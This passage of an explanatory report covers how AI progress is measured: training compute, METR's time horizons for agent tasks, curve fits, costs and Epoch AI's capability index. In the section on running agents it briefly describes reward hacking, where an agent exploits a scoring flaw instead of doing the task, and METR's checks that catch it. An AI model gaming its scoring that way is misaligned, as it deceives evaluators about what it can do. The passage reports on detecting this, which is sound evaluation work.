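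Performance also depends on the compute used to run the model. A reasoning model does better when it works on a problem for longer, so the same training run can support quite different levels of performance. *AI in 2030* puts inference at 60% to 80% of compute at large developers, and cites evidence that a tenfold increase in training compute can substitute for roughly a tenfold increase in inference compute, and vice versa.

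### Why people still use it

For all these gaps, training compute has advantages that no test score offers. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and an outsider who knows the size of a cluster can put a ceiling on it. The unit also means roughly the same thing for a 2012 image classifier as for a 2026 language model, whereas benchmarks from 2012 are useless now. (Only roughly, because Epoch AI counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one.)

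The European Union's AI Act uses a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". More models exceed a fixed threshold every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A better model trained on less compute, as GPT-5 was, can also fall below a threshold that a weaker model exceeds.

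Training compute accounts for 45% of the variation between models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. That is a large share for one measure that doesn't include data, methods or the developers' skill, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Compute tracks capability most closely when one developer scales up a fixed training recipe, which developers are doing less and less.

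### Money and supply

If the trend continues, the largest training run of 2030 will use about 10^29 FLOP, 200 times as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI's central projection is that it will run on a $200 billion cluster. In its conservative scenario, disappointing results hold investment at $30 billion, and in its aggressive scenario, investors who expect widespread automation pay for a $1 trillion cluster. The range is wide because the projection depends mostly on what investors will believe. Electricity looks less restrictive. Epoch AI calculated that data center campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which companies were already discussing for 2030, could support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

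For the next few years, the leading developers can afford much larger training runs than any they have disclosed. Training Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that its spending is growing fourfold a year.

The supply of AI computing power would take longer to constrain training runs, but it is a harder limit. A frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it is under way, according to *AI in 2030*. Suppose that total grows 2.5-fold a year while the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold. If runs also keep getting longer, the computing power a run uses at any one time needs to grow only 3.6-fold a year, and its share of the total would reach 100% in about ten years. If run length stays fixed, the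 share would double every year and reach 100% in a little over five years. Developers would have to stop well before that point because they also need chips for experiments and for customers.

The largest AI developers also have to compete with other buyers for chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers had less than half. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. The market already shows signs of strain, with the hourly price of renting a chip rising about 30% in the first months of 2026.

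Once the leading companies are using most of the world's AI compute, theirs can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI estimates that growing fourfold a year would then require spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, even with better chips. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and three doublings would take it to about 8%. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, growth in compute would slow but not stop. Even with flat budgets, companies would keep adding chips for years, and each new generation would be faster than the last.

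## The length of tasks that AI agents can finish

METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish because the compute used to train a model doesn't show what the model can do. METR's figures depend on how it chooses and times the tasks, runs the agents, and fits curves to the results.

### Choosing and timing the tasks

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks. Of these, 97 are software tasks from HCAST that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues wrote the other 66, which take between 1 and 30 seconds, to measure models from before 2023, which could complete few longer tasks.

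One of the shortest tasks is to pick out the shell script from four files, which takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to rewrite part of a financial testing tool to run on graphics chips, aiming to make it 30 times as fast.

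Each task has to be a single piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves. Debugging a complex system is a good example of a long task, because each fix reveals problems that only someone who knows the earlier work would understand. METR explains that a thousand one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

The people METR hires get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. For the original study, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half.

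People's failed attempts don't count toward a task's measured length, although only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. The people who would have needed longest are probably the most likely to fail, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Some tasks have no usable human time, so researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks in the original set. According to Nguyen and Fithian, an expert's estimate replaces the measured time for 29% of the 228 tasks in the later set, and the times for the other tasks typically come from about four attempts each.

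The time a task takes a human is a reasonable guide to how hard it is for models. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of this time accounts for about 80% of the variation between tasks in models' average success rate.

### Running the agents

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. METR picks and adjusts the scaffold on a small separate group of tasks. It then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set, with limits on time and tokens. (Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs.)

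METR scores every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is based on human performance. On RE-Bench, for example, an agent must match the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. METR also looks for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Software flags suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR changes the scores if necessary. Measuring one model usually takes at least one to two weeks.

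The software used to run a model on the tasks affects its measured time horizon. In January 2026, METR moved from its own system to Inspect, a framework built by the UK AI Security Institute. With the same models and tasks, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

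Transcripts of the runs give some idea of why horizons have lengthened. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released a year later. GPT-4 failed by repeating an action that didn't work in 12 runs, and o1 in only 2. The most common failure for o1 was giving up too early, in 16 runs. The two sets of failures aren't strictly comparable because o1 was failing at harder tasks, but recovering from mistakes matters more as tasks get longer.

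### Fitting the curve

METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success probability of one half for any β. METR chooses the h and β that best match the agent's results. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

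Two points are enough to recover the whole curve. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR gave it a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted. An 80% chance means four successes for every failure, so

(137 / 25)^β = 4, and β = ln 4 / ln 5.48 ≈ 0.815

Each doubling of task length then multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by 2^(−0.815), or about 0.57. For an eight-hour task, t / h is 480 / 137, or 3.5. Raising that to the power 0.815 gives 2.78, so the probability of success is 1 / (1 + 2.78), or 26%. The table applies the same formula to other lengths.

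| Task length in human time | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 29 seconds | 99% |
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

An agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5 should complete about a quarter of tasks that are three and a half times as long as its horizon, but fail a third of tasks that take people an hour. These rates are averages over many tasks, some of which it always completes and some of which it never does.

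### Higher reliability

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon, perhaps because small changes in the 80% horizon would change the 99% horizon a lot. The table's 99% horizon for GPT-5, 29 seconds, comes from extending the curve far beyond the two points used to draw it. It would fall to 14 seconds if the 80% horizon were 20 minutes instead of 25, and rise to 54 seconds if the 80% horizon were 30 minutes.

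Directly measuring the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time would require many more very short tasks. METR says these are harder to design and that reliable human times for them are harder to get. Flawed tasks would also matter far more. If the scoring wrongly rejected correct answers on one task in a hundred, a perfect agent would only just reach 99%. The curve also fits poorly for very short tasks, where Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success between tasks shorter than a minute and longer ones.

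The 80% horizon is easier to measure and is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but the two have grown at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days respectively. GPT-5 raised both records by about a quarter, from 20 to 25 minutes at 80% and from 110 to 137 minutes at 50%. Models have thus been moving on to longer tasks, and their success rate falls no more steeply with task length than it did before.

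Someone who needs higher reliability therefore has to wait longer for agents to handle a given task length. On GPT-5's curve, the 80% horizon is about two and a half doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Making up that difference would take 17 months if horizons double every seven months, or nine months if they double every 3.6 months. The 99% horizon is about eight doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, which would take nearly five years to make up at the slower rate and almost two and a half years at the faster one. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, but nobody has measured them well enough to check.

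### From horizons to a doubling time

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date. In the study by Kwa and colleagues, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings, in about six years. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

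Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and repeating the calculation each time. A sample with many easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon, which moves the whole line up but hardly changes its slope. The researchers are therefore more confident in the doubling time than in any single horizon.

METR has since revised both the tasks and the estimates. Kinniment and colleagues published the latest doubling time in November 2026.

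| Task set | Models released | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 tasks, original study | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 |
| 170 tasks, models added through 2025 | since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| 170 tasks, models added through 2025 | since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 |
| 228 tasks, January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | |
| 228 tasks, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 |
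| 228 tasks, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | |
| Longer tasks added, November 2026 | recent models | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | |

The drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days mostly reflects a change of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, largely because the ones it removed or altered were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored. On the new set, the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. GPT-5's horizon is now 59 times GPT-4's instead of 16 times, which amounts to almost six doublings instead of four over the same 21 months. METR thinks the new set has a slightly different mix of difficulty but is better overall.

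The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that is weaker confirmation than it looks, because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running those models on the new tasks. The early part of the line is therefore the same in both versions.

The doubling time in the November update is about 110 days, near the lower end of METR's earlier interval of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023. This suggests that the faster recent trend has continued at longer task lengths, but it is only weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

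METR's records may also have gaps. It doesn't test every leading model, and by mid-2026 it had published no horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Estimates of recent growth depend heavily on a few models, so a missing record-holder could change them.

### The ceiling

The task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time is easy to find when the agent completes most shorter tasks and fails most longer ones. When it also completes most of the longest tasks, few failures show where its limit is. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used in the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less.

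*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The task set had 19 software tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

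With so few tasks, a large difference in horizon depends on a handful of results. If an agent's success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, doubling its horizon raises its success rate on tasks at the old horizon from 50% to 64%. Among 19 tasks, that is fewer than three more successes.

The table gives the horizons of several models on the 228-task set, with the interval for each and the ratio of its upper bound to its lower bound.

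| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | 4 |
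| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12 |

A factor of 12 is more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent rate. The interval for Opus 4.6 is therefore so wide that the model's horizon could be no longer than that of Opus 4.5, which was released less than three months earlier. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

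Adding long tasks takes many hours of skilled labor if people have to do them first. If METR wanted four successful attempts at a 40-hour task, and half of all attempts failed after a similar amount of work, it would need eight attempts, or 320 hours. Eight such tasks would take as much time as all the human attempts in the original study.

### The November 2026 update

METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also added some open-ended tasks that call for judgment, on which models did much worse. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. At 3.6 months per doubling,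 going from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes a little over six months, so this roughly matches the trend's prediction for the second half of 2026.

With the longer tasks included, the strongest agents again fail some of the set, which should make it easier to find the task length at which they succeed half the time. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, as Faisal notes, and the effect of errors in them depends on how those errors vary with task length. If every estimate were twice the true time, all horizons would double and the doubling time would stay the same.

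An error that grows with task length is worse, because it changes the trend. Suppose the estimates are right for eight-hour tasks but double the true length for tasks listed at 40 hours. An increase from 8 to 40 hours would look like 2.3 doublings, but the true increase, from 8 to 20 hours, would be only 1.3. If the horizon seemed to double every 3.6 months over that range, its true doubling time would be about 6.3 months. Ruling this out would require timing more people on long tasks.

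Cotra raises a more basic doubt about whether very long projects are single tasks. Someone debugging a program for an hour can't usefully hand half the work to a colleague, but a month-long software project divides into parts fairly well, and people normally plan a project of several years as a set of smaller ones. If most long projects are collections of tasks lasting a week or two, an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, with other agents assigning and tracking the work.

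Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

### Common misreadings

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though readers often mistake it for how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the same tasks faster, because they have less to look up and often write a program in one go where a programmer would build it up gradually. An agent can also run for days without having a long horizon, if it spends them on thousands of short, separate tasks.

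A horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that an agent can do, partly because the human times are those of a newcomer. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. At those ratios, work that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about 27 minutes to an hour and a half.

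The tasks also don't involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single figure could measure how much of a job is automated.

Agents can sometimes finish tasks longer than their measured horizons. By early 2026, Cotra writes, agents had produced a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions for a computer), projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' horizons would have suggested. These projects had unusually precise specifications. Cotra thinks agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on such work, when the longest horizon on METR's own tasks was about 12 hours.

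## How the task-length trend changes with other tasks, fits and scales

METR's doubling times come from one collection of software tasks, one kind of curve and one unit, the hours a person needs to complete a task. Researchers have since varied all three. Task length still grows exponentially in most versions, but the rate differs several-fold between fields, and the horizons differ far more.

### Other fields

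METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons on nine existing benchmarks, almost entirely from published scores. To estimate how long the tasks take people, METR used whatever was available: recorded demonstrations, engineers' guesses and, in one case, a METR researcher's own attempts at the math problems.

Many benchmarks have only a published overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and how steeply success falls with task length. For those, METR assumed the same steepness as on its own tasks, where each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and then found the horizon that would produce the published score. On METR's own tasks, estimates made this way were usually within 25% of those from the full method and always within a factor of two.

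| Field | Time horizon in early to mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, math and programming contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | none |

On other sets of tasks, METR put the median doubling time for task length at about 4 months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months, although its more detailed figures put self-driving outside that range, at about 20 months. The median is close to the recent rate on METR's own tasks, so the recent trend doesn't seem to be specific to those tasks.

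A field can have much shorter task horizons than others and still be improving quickly. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or about two years at four months per doubling. Agents' short horizons on computer use may partly reflect poor tools, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined on one benchmark. Self-driving is improving slowly, with a horizon that doubles every 20 months. That gives about a fivefold gain in four years, compared with about 4,000-fold for doubling every four months.

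Time horizons mean little for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video takes about as many steps to answer as one about a short video. Length is a useful measure of difficulty only if longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. Price was also a poor guide to difficulty on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship to what the job paid.

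*WeirdML Time Horizons* tests the trend on 17 unusual machine learning problems. The task lengths are four language models' estimates of how long a typical AI researcher would need, not measured human times. On those estimates, the horizon grew from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months.

The benchmark's author also guessed the human times for three of the problems, and these guesses were 3 to 8 times lower than the language models' estimates. Adjusting all the times to match shortens the horizons by a similar factor but lengthens the doubling time by less than a month, to 5.7 months.

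The same data also give reason to doubt whether hours should be used at all. GPT-5's horizon was shorter when a solution had to score at least 90% than when 25% or 50% was enough, even though the human times already accounted for the harder target. One problem might take a person a day because it needs a clever idea, and another because it needs a lot of routine code. An AI would presumably solve the second much more easily.

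### Tasks that need judgment

All these benchmarks can be scored by computer or against an answer key. The judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update are more open-ended, and Kinniment and colleagues chose them for their relevance to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports.

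A plausible reason for the gap is that developers have improved coding and math largely through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the result immediately. A computer can't check whether a research direction is good, or can do so only months later. Still, GPT-2 would also have failed nearly all of METR's software tasks, so a poor result at one date doesn't show how fast models are improving.

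Critics also complain more broadly that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. Kwa and colleagues had anticipated this in the original study. They rated tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and their longer tasks averaged only 3.2 out of 16. They thought writing a good research paper might score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on messy and clean ones.

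That is METR's best reply, but it covers only the range of messiness in its own tasks. In its study of other fields, METR concedes that benchmarks are probably always easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are cheap to run and score are easy to train on. It doesn't know whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in any of the benchmarks.

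Those two kinds of gap lead to very different forecasts. If horizons on real work are ten times shorter than METR's but also double every 3.6 months, real work stays a year behind the benchmark. If they double only half as fast, the lag keeps growing. A thousandfold gain would then take three years on the benchmark and six in real work.

### Other curves through the same data

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the data:

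log-odds of success = a − β × f(log₂ t)

Here a is an agent's ability, t is the time a task takes people, and f converts that time into difficulty for AI. METR in effect assumes f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let f bend but never decrease, which revealed the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Elsewhere, their f was close to a straight line.

An agent's 50% horizon is the task length t at which difficulty balances ability, so that β × f(log₂ t) equals a. On the flat stretch, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty rises by one unit between 3 and 30 minutes and by three units between 30 minutes and 5 hours. Both are tenfold gains in the horizon, but the second requires three times as much improvement in the agent's ability.

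Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by fitting it to some families of tasks and predicting results on the rest. Their curve did better than a slightly improved version of METR's on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era agents, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two curves are almost the same for the strongest agents, so switching between them hardly changes the recent horizons.

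The starting point of the recent trend is less certain. GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes lies on the flat stretch, where small errors in estimated ability produce large errors in the horizon. Growing from 4 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours took 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If GPT-4's horizon were 8 minutes, the doubling time would be 5.4 months.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the agents' abilities directly, without converting them to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, a closer match than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons achieved. METR's chart may therefore measure ability better than it measures task length in hours. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth it shows, but they point out that nothing guarantees the relationship between time and difficulty will stay roughly straight for tasks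 longer than the current maximum of 30 hours.

Fitting a two-parameter curve can also shorten a model's measured horizon when the model does better. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%. The change makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) acknowledges that doing better on very long tasks can similarly lower an agent's 80% horizon, because the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. METR kept the simple curve partly because it is easy to understand.

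Replacing the logistic curve seems to matter less. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares it with exponential decay, the shape expected if a task is a chain of steps with the same risk of failure at each step. On a set of mathematical programming problems, both curves ranked the models the same way and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

Errors in the human times could also affect the results. ErnestScribbler's variations moved the doubling time by less than 10% but left room for horizons to be off by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. If the people who did the one-hour tasks would have needed 16 hours for the eight-hour ones,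 the true doubling time over that range would be a quarter shorter. This possible bias remains untested because METR hasn't published the necessary data.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that METR's two task sets share 155 tasks, so agreement between them is weak evidence against such errors.

The past trend holds under most changes of method, but this doesn't show how it will continue. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models of how horizons grow. They matched METR's data about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts diverged sharply. A good fit to a straight line on a logarithmic chart therefore does little to rule out that the trend is about to bend.

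### What the longer tasks cost

METR aims to measure the best performance an agent can reach, so it lets agents use computing power until more of it stops helping. Part of the trend could therefore come from spending more on each task. Toby Ord notes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that in about seven years, the models' parameter counts grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Cheaper computation and better methods offset some of the added cost, but nobody had published how much.

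Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at the agent's horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for it. A $20 attempt at a task that takes a person two hours costs $10 an hour, however quickly the agent works. Ord used a METR chart of horizon against spending to look for each agent's lowest hourly cost, and then for its hourly cost near the point where more spending barely lengthened the horizon.

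At their cheapest, agents cost between 40 cents an hour (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 4) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with about $120 for a software engineer. They cost much more near the limits of their abilities. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that METR's trend comes partly from rising spending that will eventually become unaffordable, and that practical use will therefore fall further and further behind the trend.

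The evidence has problems, some of which Ord points out. It covers few models, and METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1, an unusually expensive model. The method probably also overstates costs. An agent's fitted horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon, and the budget has to be large enough for those tasks. Dividing that budget by the shorter horizon makes the hourly rate look high. GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its median successful run on tasks of that length cost $1.29.

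Pricing the tokens in METR's run data makes costs look much less worrying. Leading models completed tasks near their 50% horizons for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that share didn't rise from one model to the next. Even if we count only successes that cost less than 1/32 of a person's pay, horizons since 2024 still double about every three months. These cost estimates may be too low, because agents may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap. But this bias would have to grow over time to produce the trend.

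The two accounts can be reconciled. In another essay, listed in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord argues that most recent gains in reasoning come from using far more compute each time a model runs. The cost of that compute can still be a small share of a human wage, because the wage for a task grows with its length. Some of the trend therefore comes from using more inference compute, and horizons would grow more slowly if users could spend only a fixed sum per task. The available data don't show that they would grow much more slowly if spending were limited to a fixed share of what a person would cost.

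Even if attempts cost little, repeating them doesn't turn a 50% success rate into a high one. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an agent attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. An agent that fails once will often fail again, and someone has to notice the failure.

### One index from many benchmarks

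Epoch AI's capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, does without human times altogether. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%. The slope α is high for a benchmark whose questions are about equally hard, so a slightly better model scores much higher. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores.

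Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both, because those models' scores show how much harder one benchmark is than the other. The index can therefore cover years in which every individual benchmark went from too hard to too easy.

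The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. Predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI later rescaled the index, and GPT-5 now scores 150.

Ho and colleagues also compared the index with METR's horizons and found that a simple formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon:

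horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Every 0.19-unit increase in capability doubles the horizon. The table compares the formula's results with METR's measurements on its later set of 228 tasks.

| Model | Capability, original scale | Horizon from the formula | Horizon measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
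| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, capability rose by about one unit on the index, and the horizon in the formula grew 48-fold. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. That progress is a straight line on the index but exponential in hours, where the horizon grows 7.6-fold a year, or doubles every 4.1 months. (Ho and colleagues give a doubling time of about five months in one place and about four in another.)

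According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with only 6 for models that don't reason at length. If horizons double every 3.6 months at that pace, one doubling corresponds to about 4 points, so 6 points a year would mean a doubling every eight or nine months. This conversion is rough, but it suggests how much of the recent pace depends on reasoning models.

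### Why no scale has equal steps

There may be no answer to which chart shows the true shape of progress. Lewis argues that an answer would require an interval scale, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same difference in temperature. No measure of AI capability has this property. Similarly, a student who gets six out of ten answers right is probably better at math than one who gets four, but not 50% better.

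The spacing between models on the index depends on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues assumed. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark scores just as well and would space the models somewhat differently. Lewis considers this a minor problem, because the broad trend would look much the same. The benchmarks also change as researchers design new ones to separate the latest models, which is a more serious problem.

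Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many of them test the math, coding and multi-step reasoning that reasoning models are especially good at. Part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from the newer benchmarks. METR's acceleration may have a similar cause, because it begins at about the point where models had mastered the shortest tasks and moved on to a different set of longer ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark, has no visible bend in 2024, though it includes few earlier models. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would look much the same.

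METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that this comparison uses ECI. "Twice as fast" has a definite meaning only if a one-point gain on ECI represents as much progress in 2026 as it did in 2024.

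Lewis argues that equal amounts of human time needn't be equal amounts of capability, so time horizons may not escape the problem even though an hour is a fixed unit. On METR's tasks, the logarithm of a model's horizon rises almost linearly with the plain share of tasks it completes, and the horizon doubles with about every 6 extra percentage points. That share has risen roughly in a straight line over time, with a steeper slope since 2024, and the trend becomes exponential when METR expresses the share in hours.

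Lewis suggests that the trend is exponential because of how long tasks take people. Each increase in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, and a less able person typically takes some constant multiple of an abler person's time. If an AI's ability improved at a constant rate, the length of the tasks it can do, measured in human hours, would then grow exponentially.

Treating hours of task length as a direct measure of capability also leads to odd conclusions. METR's later estimates give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719 minutes. By this measure, the 426-minute gain between the two versions would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The exact numbers are very uncertain, but any exponential with a short enough doubling time produces comparisons like this.

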